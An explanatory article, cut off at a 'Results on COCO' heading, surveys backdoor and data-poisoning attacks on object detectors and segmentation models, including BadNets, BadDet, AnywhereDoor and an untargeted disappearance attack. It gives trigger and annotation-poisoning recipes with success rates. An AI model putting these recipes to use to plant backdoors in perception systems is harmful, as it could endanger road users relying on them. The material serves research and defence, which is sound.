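# Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection and Segmentation Models

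## What is a backdoor, and how do detectors and segmentation models differ from classifiers?

A backdoor attack alters a machine-learning model during training so that it makes an error chosen by the attacker when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs, the model performs as its owner expects. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, but self-driving cars and surveillance systems depend more on two other kinds of vision model. An object detector draws boxes round the things in a picture and names each one. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Attackers can plant backdoors in these models too, and the possible errors are more varied. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian, or a segmentation model can label the pedestrian as road, while the rest of the scene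 stays correct.

Attackers have a chance to plant a backdoor because few organisations build a vision model entirely by themselves. Most collect images from the web, pay outsiders to label them, rent training from a cloud provider, or start from a network that somebody else has trained. Any of these can give an attacker some influence over what the model learns.

### The classifier case

Take a training set of $N$ images $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$. The attacker picks some of the images, stamps the trigger on them (a small white square in one corner, say) and changes their labels to a target class. The victim then trains on the mixture in the usual way. Training strengthens whatever features predict the labels, and the white square predicts the target label very well, so the network learns the square alongside the real features of cats and trucks. In notation adapted from the survey by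 Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, the poisoned dataset is

$$\mathcal{D}_p = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i \notin I} \;\cup\; \{(T(x_i),\, y_t)\}_{i \in I}, \qquad \rho = \frac{|I|}{N}$$

where $I$ is the set of chosen images, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, $y_t$ is the target label and $\rho$ is the poisoning rate.

The attacker has two goals for the trained model $f$, which researchers measure separately. The first is to keep clean accuracy, the probability that $f(x) = y$ on unmodified test images, the same as it would be without the attack. The second is to maximize the attack success rate (ASR), the probability that $f(T(x)) = y_t$ on test images with the trigger added.

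Papers differ in which images they count when calculating attack success rate. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) leaves out test images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, so ordinary mistakes are excluded. For attacks that accept any wrong label, it counts any change from a correct label to a wrong one.

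### BadNets, and a detector in 2017

Much of this literature goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. The paper examines whether the trainer could pass that check and still deliver a compromised model.

Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that their ordinary network classified with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner. They copied a share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabelled them and retrained the network. They ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every ordered pair of different digits. The network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit for at most 0.09% of triggered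 images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to classify every triggered digit as the next digit up. This attack failed on an average of 0.56% of triggered images. The error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the ordinary network, so a customer with only clean validation images would have found nothing wrong.

The second test is more relevant here because it targeted an object detector. Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on 8,612 images of American roads with three classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The backdoored detectors labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean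 signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by the detector without a backdoor, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the model with the bomb trigger. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then tried a random-label attack, in which they gave each triggered sign a random wrong class. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The detector without the backdoor still scored 82.0% on signs with the same yellow square, so little of the drop came from the sticker covering part of the sign. In a last experiment, they retrained part of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as a customer who downloaded it might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, so some of the backdoor survived.

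These results qualify later claims about which backdoor attack on object detection came first. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) describe their attack as the first on this task to their knowledge, with a footnote on a concurrent paper called BadDet. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) credits BadDet with introducing such attacks. But Gu and colleagues had put a backdoor in a Faster R-CNN five years before BadDet and the paper by Luo, Li and colleagues, and in one version of their attack, any wrong label would do. Their attacks targeted only the class attached to a sign, and they scored the accuracy of that class. The later papers broke new ground by trying to make detectors miss objects or report ones that were not there, which none of Gu and colleagues' attacks aimed to do.

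### What success looks like on a classifier

The classifier experiment has since become routine. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran twelve attacks on four datasets and four network designs, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training images. Without a defence, ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up. It poisons 5% or 10% of the training images by adding a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, which covers less than 1% of the picture, to the corner of a 32 × 32 image.

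Attack success rates near 100% are normal. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports rates between 99.6% and 100% for four standard attacks before any defence. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reached 100% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, with only 1% of the images poisoned, and kept clean accuracy within one or two points of an unpoisoned model's across its four datasets. Attacks also work on classifiers much simpler than deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested such classifiers on small greyscale images, and every attack had a success rate of at least 96.7%.

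Attacks can fail when too few images are poisoned. With ten poisoned images in the whole training set, *TARE* (2026) measured an ASR of 0.9% for the BadNets attack, compared with 0.8% for a model trained without the trigger. An attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole image reached 13.4%, also with ten poisoned images. Attacks that leave the labels correct need more poisoned images. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two of them reached only 48.2% and 1.8% when the attacker altered a tenth of the target class, which would be 1% of all images in a balanced ten-class dataset.

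Most published figures come from easier conditions than these. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, found that only 5% of defence papers tested a poisoning rate as low as 0.5%. A fair baseline for attacks that change labels is therefore an ASR above 95% on triggered images, with 1% to 10% of training images poisoned and a drop of one or two percentage points in clean accuracy.

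### From one label to many boxes

A classifier computes one score per class for the whole image and outputs the highest-scoring class. An attacker can therefore change only which of these classes the model outputs.

A detector outputs a list of varying length, in which each entry holds a box and a confidence for every class. Training annotations have a matching form. Luo and colleagues write the annotation of one object as $[\hat{x}, \hat{y}, w, h, c]$, where $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ is the centre of the box, $w$ and $h$ are its width and height, and $c$ is the class. Faster R-CNN produces its list in three stages. One network turns the image into a grid of features, a second proposes regions that might contain an object, and a third labels each region with a class or "no object" and adjusts the edges of its box.

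Detectors also have two steps that classifiers lack. During training, the software matches candidate boxes to true objects, usually by overlap. It trains the matched candidates towards the object's class and position, and the rest towards background. At test time, several boxes often land on the same object, so a filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. Some newer detectors, such as DINO, match each true object with exactly one prediction during training and can work without the filter. This difference also affects how well a detector learns a backdoor.

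In a detector, background works as one more class. Dunnett and colleagues point out that making an object disappear amounts to misclassifying it as background. They also found that a detector can output two boxes for one triggered object, one with the attacker's class and one with the true class. An attacker who wants a stop sign detected as a speed limit sign therefore has to suppress the correct box as well as produce the wrong one. A classifier outputs only one label, so producing the wrong label already suppresses the correct one.

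### A class for every pixel

A segmentation model has no list of objects at all. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, describe its output for an image of $H \times W$ pixels as a table of confidences $c_{i,j,k}$, one for each pixel $(i,j)$ and each of $K$ classes. The model labels each pixel with its most confident class:

$$y_{i,j} = \arg\max_{k} \; c_{i,j,k}$$

A semantic segmentation model assigns every pixel exactly one class, so to erase a pedestrian, an attacker has to make the model label those pixels as something else, such as road. Zhang and colleagues separate countable objects (cars, people) from what the field calls stuff (sky, grass, road). Stuff has the same role in these models as background has in a detector.

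The recipe for poisoning carries over to both tasks with one change. Luo and colleagues write the altered part of the training set as

$$\mathcal{D}_m = \{(G_x(x),\, G_a(a)) \mid (x, a) \in \mathcal{D}_s\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the part that the attacker selected, $G_x$ alters the image and $G_a$ alters the annotation. For a classifier, $G_a$ replaces one label. For a detector it can change the class of one box, delete the box or add a false one. For a segmentation model it repaints a region of the label map.

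The rest of the annotation normally stays correct, which makes the second goal, normal behaviour, harder to meet. A backdoored classifier only needs to behave normally on images without the trigger. With a detector or segmentation model, the attacker may also want correct labels for the other objects in an image that contains the trigger, such as the unmarked cars in a street scene where one car carries it.

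It also makes the poisoning rate ambiguous. If an attacker alters one of the thirty boxes in a photograph, the whole photograph counts as poisoned when the rate is measured by image, but only a thirtieth of its objects do when the rate is measured by object.

### Scoring a small street scene

Imagine a photograph 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, with two cars and a pedestrian. Each car fills a true box 40 pixels wide and 20 tall. The basic measure of a prediction's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$ divided by their combined area:

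$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, a predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right shares 600 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 1,000 pixels, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.60. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

Suppose the detector reports three cars. The scorer goes through the boxes in order of confidence, highest first, here with a threshold of 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true cars found.

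| Confidence | Reported box | IoU | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Left car, 10 pixels too far right | 0.60 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | Left car again, 10 pixels too far left | 0.60 | No, duplicate | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | Right car | 0.90 | Yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |

The two boxes on the left car have an IoU of only 0.33 with each other, so a duplicate filter set at 0.5 keeps both. Average precision is the mean, over all recall levels, of the best precision available at that level or higher. Here the best precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and 2/3 beyond it, so average precision is 0.83. If a correct detection requires an IoU of at least 0.75 with the true box, only the box on the right car counts, and average precision for cars drops to 0.17.

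Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all classes. If the detector reports the pedestrian once, with an IoU of 0.8, that class scores 1 at both thresholds, and mAP is 0.92 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.58 at 0.75. Papers that use COCO, the standard detection dataset, label these single-threshold scores AP50 and AP75. The main mAP they report is an average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

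If a backdoor now removes the pedestrian's box, mAP at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.92 to 0.42. The duplicate car box also lowered the score, so a fall in mAP alone does not prove that a box disappeared.

The usual score for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), the average over classes of the IoU between each class's predicted and true regions. Suppose that in the same photograph, cars cover 1,600 pixels, the pedestrian covers 200, road covers 8,200 and buildings cover the other 10,000. A backdoored model labels everything correctly except the pedestrian, which it labels as road. IoU is 1 for cars, 1 for buildings, 0.98 for road and 0 for pedestrians, so the mIoU is 0.74 even though 99% of the pixels are correct. On a real test set, researchers normally pool the pixel counts from all images before computing IoU, so mislabeling one pedestrian among thousands would hardly change the score.

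mAP and mIoU were originally measures of ordinary performance, and they replace a classifier's accuracy on clean images. To measure the attack, Abbasi and colleagues extend ASR to the fraction of triggered inputs that show the intended error, such as a missed detection or a wrong mask. Papers differ on whether an "input" means an image, an object or a pixel.

### What the attacker controls

A success rate also depends on how much of the training the attacker could influence. In a poison-only attack, the attacker alters some of the training data and nothing else. In Luo and colleagues' version, the attacker neither knows nor controls the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the training schedule or the model's structure. Such an attacker could be someone who contributes pictures to a public dataset or a dishonest labelling contractor. Luo and colleagues call this the hardest setting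 for an attacker and the one with the most threat scenarios, which seems right, since it requires only that the victim use the data.

In a training-control attack the adversary can also alter the training procedure. Gu and colleagues allowed theirs to change any setting, or even write the network's weights by hand, so long as the customer got the architecture they had ordered and the accuracy they expected. They used some of that freedom, and in certain digit experiments had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge. Wu and colleagues nonetheless list BadNets as a data-poisoning attack, because the method itself needs only altered images and labels. (Abbasi and colleagues describe a further route, in which the attacker tampers with the weights of a finished model.)

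Dunnett and colleagues assume control of training and use it to add a penalty to the detector's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{det}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{atk}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the normal detection loss and $\lambda$ weights the penalty $\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{atk}}$, which grows whenever a predicted box overlaps a triggered object and still has high confidence in the object's true class. They defend the assumption by arguing that companies often outsource training or start from other people's weights. They also argue, from their own experiments, that poisoned data alone doesn't reliably implant backdoors in detectors, even at much higher poisoning rates. That would make detectors quite different from classifiers, for which relabelling a few per cent of the images is usually enough.

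A poison-only attack can still be complex. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe can alter only a small share of the images and label maps, and has no access to the victim's model. Before releasing the poisoned data, the attacker trains a substitute model on that share plus similar images from elsewhere, and uses it to search for an effective trigger. The substitute should closely match the victim's architecture, which the attacker has to guess from commonly used designs.

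## Which errors can a backdoor cause, and what do "untargeted" and "hidden" mean?

A backdoor can make a detector report an object that is not there, give a real object the wrong class, or miss a real object. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) built a backdoor for each of these errors, including two for misclassification, one that changes the class of only the object carrying the trigger and one that changes the class of every object in the picture. *ODPure* (2026) still uses much the same scheme, sorting attacks on detectors into misclassification, disappearance and generation. A single backdoor can also cause all three errors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) cites an attack, Detector Collapse, that does so for every object in a scene.

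### The four attacks of BadDet

All four are poison-only attacks. The main experiments used "person" as the attacker's chosen class and a small chessboard pattern as the trigger, blended half and half with the pixels underneath.

For the **generation attack**, the attacker puts the trigger at a random place in a training image and adds a false "person" box centred on it. If the trigger has its top left corner at $(a, b)$ and measures $W_t \times H_t$ pixels, and the false box measures $W_b \times H_b$, the box runs from

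$$\left(a + \tfrac{W_t - W_b}{2},\; b + \tfrac{H_t - H_b}{2}\right) \quad \text{to} \quad \left(a + \tfrac{W_t + W_b}{2},\; b + \tfrac{H_t + H_b}{2}\right)$$

The true boxes stay unchanged. At test time, the detector reports a person wherever the trigger appears. It learned to draw a false box of 30 × 60 pixels in response to a trigger of only 9 × 9 pixels.

For **regional misclassification**, the attacker puts a trigger in the top left corner of every box that does not contain a person, then changes the class of those boxes to "person" and keeps their coordinates the same. At test time, a trigger on a car makes the detector report a person with the car's bounding box.

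In **global misclassification**, the attacker places one trigger in the top left corner of a training image and relabels every box as "person". At test time, the trigger should make the detector label every object as a person, including objects far from the trigger.

In the **disappearance attack**, the attacker puts a trigger on every person in the chosen images and deletes the boxes around those people but keeps all other boxes. The trained detector should then fail to detect a person who carries the trigger.

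Chan and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, two detectors that were standard at the time. YOLOv3 predicts boxes without a separate stage for proposing regions. They used COCO, which has 80 classes, and the older PASCAL VOC, which has 20. The table gives their 2022 success rates. Success is counted per trigger for the generation attack and per object for the other three. The poisoning rate is the share of images altered.

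| Attack | Poisoning rate | Trigger (pixels) | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

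Generation was by far the easiest, with the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to memorise what the trigger looks like. To make a person disappear, it has to learn that the trigger cancels the features of a person, which are still in the picture. They put the low regional rates on COCO down to its many small objects, and the low global rates to the distance between the trigger and the objects. (YOLOv3 has the same rate on VOC for both misclassification attacks, although the text of the paper says that the global rate is lower on the same model and dataset. The average precision for the attacker's class differs, at 70.5 and 53.0, so one of the two success rates may be a copying error.)

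A box counted as correct only if its confidence and its overlap with the object both exceeded 0.5. A person "disappeared" if the confidence fell below 0.5, so some of the missing people may have survived as weak detections, though the average confidence of the vanished boxes was below 0.22. The trigger did not work simply by covering people up, because detectors without a backdoor lost fewer than 5% of them when the researchers added the same patches. The misclassification rates have a more serious weakness, which matters in the later re-tests, because they count boxes with the attacker's class without checking whether the detector also reports the true class.

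When Chan and colleagues changed the chosen class from people to sheep, generation still worked on 98.7% of triggers, but disappearance fell to 37.2% of sheep. They attribute the drop to the small number of sheep in the dataset. However, the poisoning rate also fell from 20% to 1%, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

The errors differed most in how well they survived further training. Chan and colleagues took detectors with backdoors learned from COCO and fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, as someone who downloaded a model might do. On Faster R-CNN, generation still worked on 93.8% of triggers and disappearance on 63.0% of people. Regional misclassification worked on only 18.1% of objects and global misclassification on 13.9%. The researchers argue that classes with the same name look different in the two datasets. For example, VOC's television class includes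 computer monitors, and only 5% of the objects in that class were still misclassified as people, compared with 38% of cars.

### Two questions inside "untargeted"

In BadDet's generation and misclassification attacks, the "target class" is the wrong class that the detector predicts, but in its disappearance attack, it is the class of the objects that the detector misses. "Untargeted" can likewise mean either that the trigger works on objects of any class or that the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

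Dunnett and colleagues use "untargeted" to describe the victims, calling a disappearance attack targeted if it removes objects of one class and untargeted if it removes any object. Luo and colleagues, who put the word in their title, introduce it in terms of the outcome, describing earlier attacks as targeted because each had a specific target label. Research on classifiers normally uses it for the outcome too.

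*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack with an unpredictable outcome, designed to protect datasets from unauthorised use. The owner adds triggers to part of a public image collection before releasing it. If somebody trains a model on the collection without permission, the owner can find out by showing the model triggered images. An ordinary backdoor would also work, but anyone who discovered the trigger could then force the model to give one particular label, so Li, Bai and colleagues wanted a watermark whose errors nobody could control.

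Their simpler version gives each triggered training image a label drawn at random from all the classes. They measure how unpredictable the resulting errors are by taking the test images of one true class $j$, recording the share that the model assigns to each class, and computing the entropy $H$ of those shares, $P^{(j)}$. With $N_j$ images in class $j$, $N$ in total and $K$ classes, the score is

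$$D_p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} N_j \, H\!\left(P^{(j)}\right)$$

A score of zero means that the model gives the same answer for all images of a class. On CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training images poisoned, the standard BadNets attack had a success rate of 100% and a score of zero. The random-label watermark had a success rate of 92.3% and a score of 2.25. These are about what random guessing would produce, since a random answer among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time and has an entropy of 2.30 if the logarithms are natural.

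Someone who looks through the dataset could notice the random labels, so the second version keeps every label correct and alters only the images. It has to anticipate what the victim's training will do:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_s} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(x;\theta); w^*),\, y\big) + \lambda\, H\big(f(G(x;\theta); w^*)\big) \Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_p} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;w),\, y\big)$$

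The right-hand part finds the weights $w^*$ a victim would get by training on the poisoned data $\mathcal{D}_p$. The left-hand part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the image generator $G$ so that a model with those weights makes large errors on the altered images and spreads its confidence over many classes. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the spread matters. On CIFAR-10, this version fooled the classifier on 89.8% of images, but the errors were easier to predict (a score of 1.26), and clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.0%. On 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the random-label version succeeded on 82.0% of images and the correct-label version on 74.0%.

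The owner checks a suspect model by comparing its confidence in the true label with and without the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 test of the random-label version, the trigger lowered this confidence by an average of 0.76 in a model trained on the marked data and by 0.002 in an independent model.

Li, Bai and colleagues call their watermark harmless because an attacker cannot choose the error. That seems too generous, since a car that misreads a stop sign may be in danger whichever wrong sign it sees. In the same year, Luo and colleagues presented their untargeted attack on detectors as more threatening than an attack on a classifier, because the detector misses objects altogether. Yiming Li, Yong Jiang and Shu-Tao Xia co-wrote both papers.

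The table covers the two questions separately. An outcome is "fixed" if the attacker can predict the model's output for a given object.

| | Fixed outcome | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims from one class** | Chan and colleagues: marked people disappear. Gu and colleagues: one digit becomes another; stop signs become speed-limit signs | No attack discussed here |
| **Victims from any class** | Luo and colleagues: any marked object disappears. Gu and colleagues: every digit becomes the next one up | Li, Bai and colleagues: the watermark. Gu and colleagues: road signs with random labels |

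BadNets appears in three cells because Gu and colleagues tried several versions. Most later papers use "BadNets" to mean the version that gives every triggered image the same target label. That version belongs in the bottom left cell. Gu and colleagues' random-label attack on road signs contradicts the statement by Li, Bai and colleagues that, to their knowledge, all existing backdoor attacks were targeted.

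### Is disappearance a kind of misclassification?

Luo and colleagues' attack belongs in the left-hand column only if "nothing" counts as a fixed answer. Dunnett and colleagues argue that a vanished object has been misclassified as background, which would make "nothing" a fixed answer.

A backdoor can make a detector assign an object to the attacker's class or to background. Faster R-CNN has an explicit score for background, while other detectors score each class separately and treat a box as background when all the scores are low. The training penalty that Dunnett and colleagues designed works for both errors without modification. It lowers only the true class's score, and the ordinary training loss then steers the detector towards the attacker's class or background, depending on the labels. On COCO, their versions of both attacks succeeded on 97% to 99% of triggered objects across three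 detectors.

A detector that scores classes separately, however, has no background score to raise, so an attacker only needs to suppress the true class's score to make an object disappear. To cause misclassification, the attacker must also make the detector confident in a wrong class. It might be more accurate to call misclassification a disappearance with a replacement than to call disappearance a special case of misclassification.

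The success rates do not prove that the marked objects became background, either. Dunnett and colleagues count a disappearance whenever the detector no longer outputs the original class, so a pedestrian labeled as a bicycle would count as a disappearance. Chan and colleagues' fine-tuning results don't settle whether the two errors work differently inside the model. Disappearance survived fine-tuning much better than misclassification, but all the objects in the disappearance test were people, while the misclassification tests covered many classes, some of which changed meaning between datasets.

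Luo and colleagues' attack is untargeted in the sense that its victims can be objects of any class. Its outcome is targeted, because the attacker knows before the test that the detector should report nothing at the marked object. If "nothing" counted as another label, a perfect version of the attack would score zero on Li, Bai and colleagues' measure of unpredictability, the same as BadNets.

### Four senses of "hidden"

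"Hidden" can refer to the model's behaviour, the trigger's appearance, the labels in the training data or the extent of the error. An attack can be hidden in one of these ways and obvious in another.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses "hidden" to mean that the backdoor is dormant until triggered. This is true of every backdoor, so the word does not mean that the attack is unusually stealthy.

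Despite the word "hidden" in the title, the main trigger in Li, Li and colleagues' experiments is a visible black line eight pixels wide. They list an unobtrusive trigger among the attacker's goals, and they also test ordinary objects as triggers, such as a wall already in the scene, which requires no change to the image. Luo and colleagues use a visible white patch. Chan and colleagues' chessboard is visible at the strength they normally used, but a much fainter version, with a blending weight of 0.1, barely affected the success of their generation and misclassification attacks. The correct-label watermark is invisible to people and differs from image to image.

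Labels can reveal an attack even when the trigger does not. An inspector comparing images with their labels would find nothing wrong in the correct-label watermark attack, but would find people labelled as palm trees in one of Li, Li and colleagues' attacks. Luo and colleagues' attack removes the boxes around marked objects. The researchers argue that nobody would be suspicious of these missing boxes, because human annotators often miss objects in crowded pictures. This is plausible, though they did not test it on human inspectors.

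An attacker can also limit how much of the output is wrong. Li, Li and colleagues first copied the BadNets approach by training a segmentation model to output the label map of one particular road scene for every triggered image. Anyone who compared that output with the image would notice the error. Their fine-grained attack can change only the labels of pixels showing people and leave the rest of the scene correct, which is much harder to spot in use. With the black line as its trigger, this attack is hidden in two of the four senses. Its behaviour is dormant and its error is confined, but its trigger and false labels are visible.

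### Choosing the error at test time

The attacks described so far fix the error before training. *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the error and its victims when using the trigger. In this training-control attack, the attacker trains the detector, distributes it (for instance, through a model download site) and then submits images with the trigger for whichever error they want at the time.

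A detector can make too many different errors for an attacker to plant a separate trigger for each one. Lu and colleagues count $K^2 - K + 4$ possible errors for $K$ classes, or 384 for VOC and 6,324 for COCO. (This is slightly too low, because there are $K(K-1)$ ways to turn one class into a different one, and they count $(K-1)^2$.) When they adapted BadNets to use a separate trigger for each error, it succeeded on only 9.7% of objects when the task was to turn one chosen class into another.

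Lu and colleagues solve this by building triggers from parts. A small network receives two lists of zeros and ones, one marking the classes to remove and the other the classes to generate. It produces a pattern for each list and adds the two together. To turn people into buses, the attacker marks people for removal and buses for generation, so the detector does not need to learn a separate trigger for that pair. When they removed the two-part design, success fell sharply for every kind of error.

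The finished pattern is a 30 × 30 pixel tile that changes each pixel by at most 5% of the full range. The attacker repeats it across the whole image so that every region the detector examines contains some of it. The pattern-making network and the detector learn together, and half of the images in each training batch carry a trigger and altered labels.

Later papers describe this trigger inconsistently. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a single trigger at arbitrary locations, while Dunnett and colleagues describe changes specific to each image. According to Lu and colleagues, the pattern depends on the error the attacker wants, not on the image, and covers the entire picture. An attacker would therefore need access to the image or video stream and could not simply put a sticker on an object.

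The table shows the five options and their success rates. DETR is a detector built on the transformer, a network design from language processing.

| Option at test time | Labels in training | VOC: Faster R-CNN / DETR / YOLOv3 | COCO: Faster R-CNN / DETR / YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | Delete all boxes | 97.5% / 96.6% / 99.9% | 97.1% / 94.9% / 96.5% |
| Remove one class | Delete that class's boxes | 86.2% / 91.1% / 97.5% | 54.1% / 55.5% / 54.7% |
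| Misclassify everything | Move each object to the next class on the list | 97.8% / 99.6% / 95.6% | 98.9% / 98.6% / 79.6% |
| Turn one class into another | Change that class only | 80.6% / 83.0% / 52.2% | 58.0% / 59.6% / 31.4% |
| Generate false objects | Add shifted copies of the true boxes | 88.8% / 98.3% / 50.7% | 98.1% / 99.3% / 49.0% |

Lu and colleagues use "untargeted" for the options that affect everything and for the generation option. Here too, an "untargeted" attack can have a predictable outcome. In their untargeted misclassification, every object should move to the next class in the dataset's numbering, much as Gu and colleagues' digits moved up by one. Although the training rule specifies the new class, the scoring accepts any change of class.

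On COCO, the attack worked on at least 94.9% of objects when it tried to remove all of them, but on only about 55% when it tried to remove one chosen class. Clean mAP fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points across the six models, which is a small drop given how many options the attack offers.

The rates for different options do not all measure the same thing. Removal and misclassification rates count boxes, comparing the detector's output before and after the attacker adds the trigger. The generation rate counts images, and an image is a success if it gains at least one extra box anywhere. Chan and colleagues required a false object of the right class on the trigger, so their 98.1% for Faster R-CNN on VOC met a stricter test than Lu and colleagues' 88.8% on the same dataset.

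The figures for turning one class into another are also limited. According to their appendix, Lu and colleagues used only five classes for this attack: person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike. That gives 20 combinations, most of them between vehicles, although they write of hundreds of possible combinations and of misclassifying any class as any other.

The success rates for attacks on one class cover only that class, so they do not show whether the detector still finds other objects. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses them, especially when the chosen class is common, such as "person". An attack meant to hide only pedestrians might also hide some cars, which would make the error easier to notice.

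## How does the untargeted attack make marked objects disappear?

Luo and colleagues use a much simpler method than AnywhereDoor's. Their poison-only attack makes two edits for each selected object, one to the image and one to the annotation. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in 2023.

### Two edits to each object

The attacker picks objects at random from the training set and blends a trigger into the image of each one:

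$$G_x(x) = \lambda \otimes t + (1 - \lambda) \otimes x$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ is the trigger pattern, $\lambda$ gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A weight of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the trigger. At a weight of 0.5, a white trigger (brightness 255) over a pixel of brightness 100 gives a brightness of about 178. Luo and colleagues call $\lambda$ the transparency, although a higher value makes the trigger more opaque. In their digital tests, they replaced the pixels outright.

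The attack's main trigger is a white patch in the centre of the object, a tenth as wide and a tenth as tall as the object's box, so it covers 1% of the box's area. On an object 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, the patch is 20 × 10 pixels. On an object 20 pixels square, it is only 2 × 2 pixels.

The attacker also edits the object's annotation:

$$G_a([\hat{x}, \hat{y}, w, h, c]) = [\hat{x}, \hat{y}, 0, 0, c]$$

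The attack changes an annotation such as $[300, 220, 200, 100, \text{bus}]$ to $[300, 220, 0, 0, \text{bus}]$. The centre and class stay the same, but the box no longer has any area. Elsewhere in the paper, Luo and colleagues describe this step as removing the box, but some detectors respond differently to a zero-sized annotation than to a deleted one.

Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of objects in their main experiments, but the share of altered images can be much higher. A photograph with seven objects, for example, has a 30% chance of containing at least one that the attacker has altered. The 5% rate therefore does not show that they needed less poisoned data than Chan and colleagues, who altered 20% of images in their main disappearance attack.

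### Why the detector learns to report nothing

Luo and colleagues describe the backdoor as a hidden link between the trigger and the wrong prediction, but they do not trace how training creates it. The matching step in ordinary detector training explains most of how this link forms.

Take a candidate box that fits the bus exactly. With the original annotation, its IoU with the true box is 1, so training pushes the candidate towards "bus". Once the attacker has set the width and height to zero, the overlap has no area and the IoU is 0. The training software then has no object to match with this candidate and treats it as background. For a detector with an explicit background score, the classification loss for candidate $j$ is

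$$\ell_j = \begin{cases} -\log p_j(c) & \text{if } j \text{ overlaps a true box of class } c \text{ enough} \\ -\log p_j(\text{background}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the detector gives to each answer. The same thing happens to every candidate on the marked bus. Unmarked buses elsewhere in the dataset still train the detector to answer "bus", and the only consistent difference between the two groups is the white patch. The network can reduce its loss by learning that an object with the patch counts as background. Because the attacker chose objects from every class, the patch is also the only feature that the marked objects share, so the rule does not depend on the class.

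Placing the patch at the object's centre probably helps. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a correct box must cover at least half of the true one, which a rectangle cannot do without reaching the centre. Every box that could count as a detection therefore contains part of the trigger. But a slightly misplaced box can miss a trigger in the corner, like the one in Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification attack.

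The attack still has to suppress every candidate on the object, because a single one with high confidence is enough for a detection.

### Results on COCO

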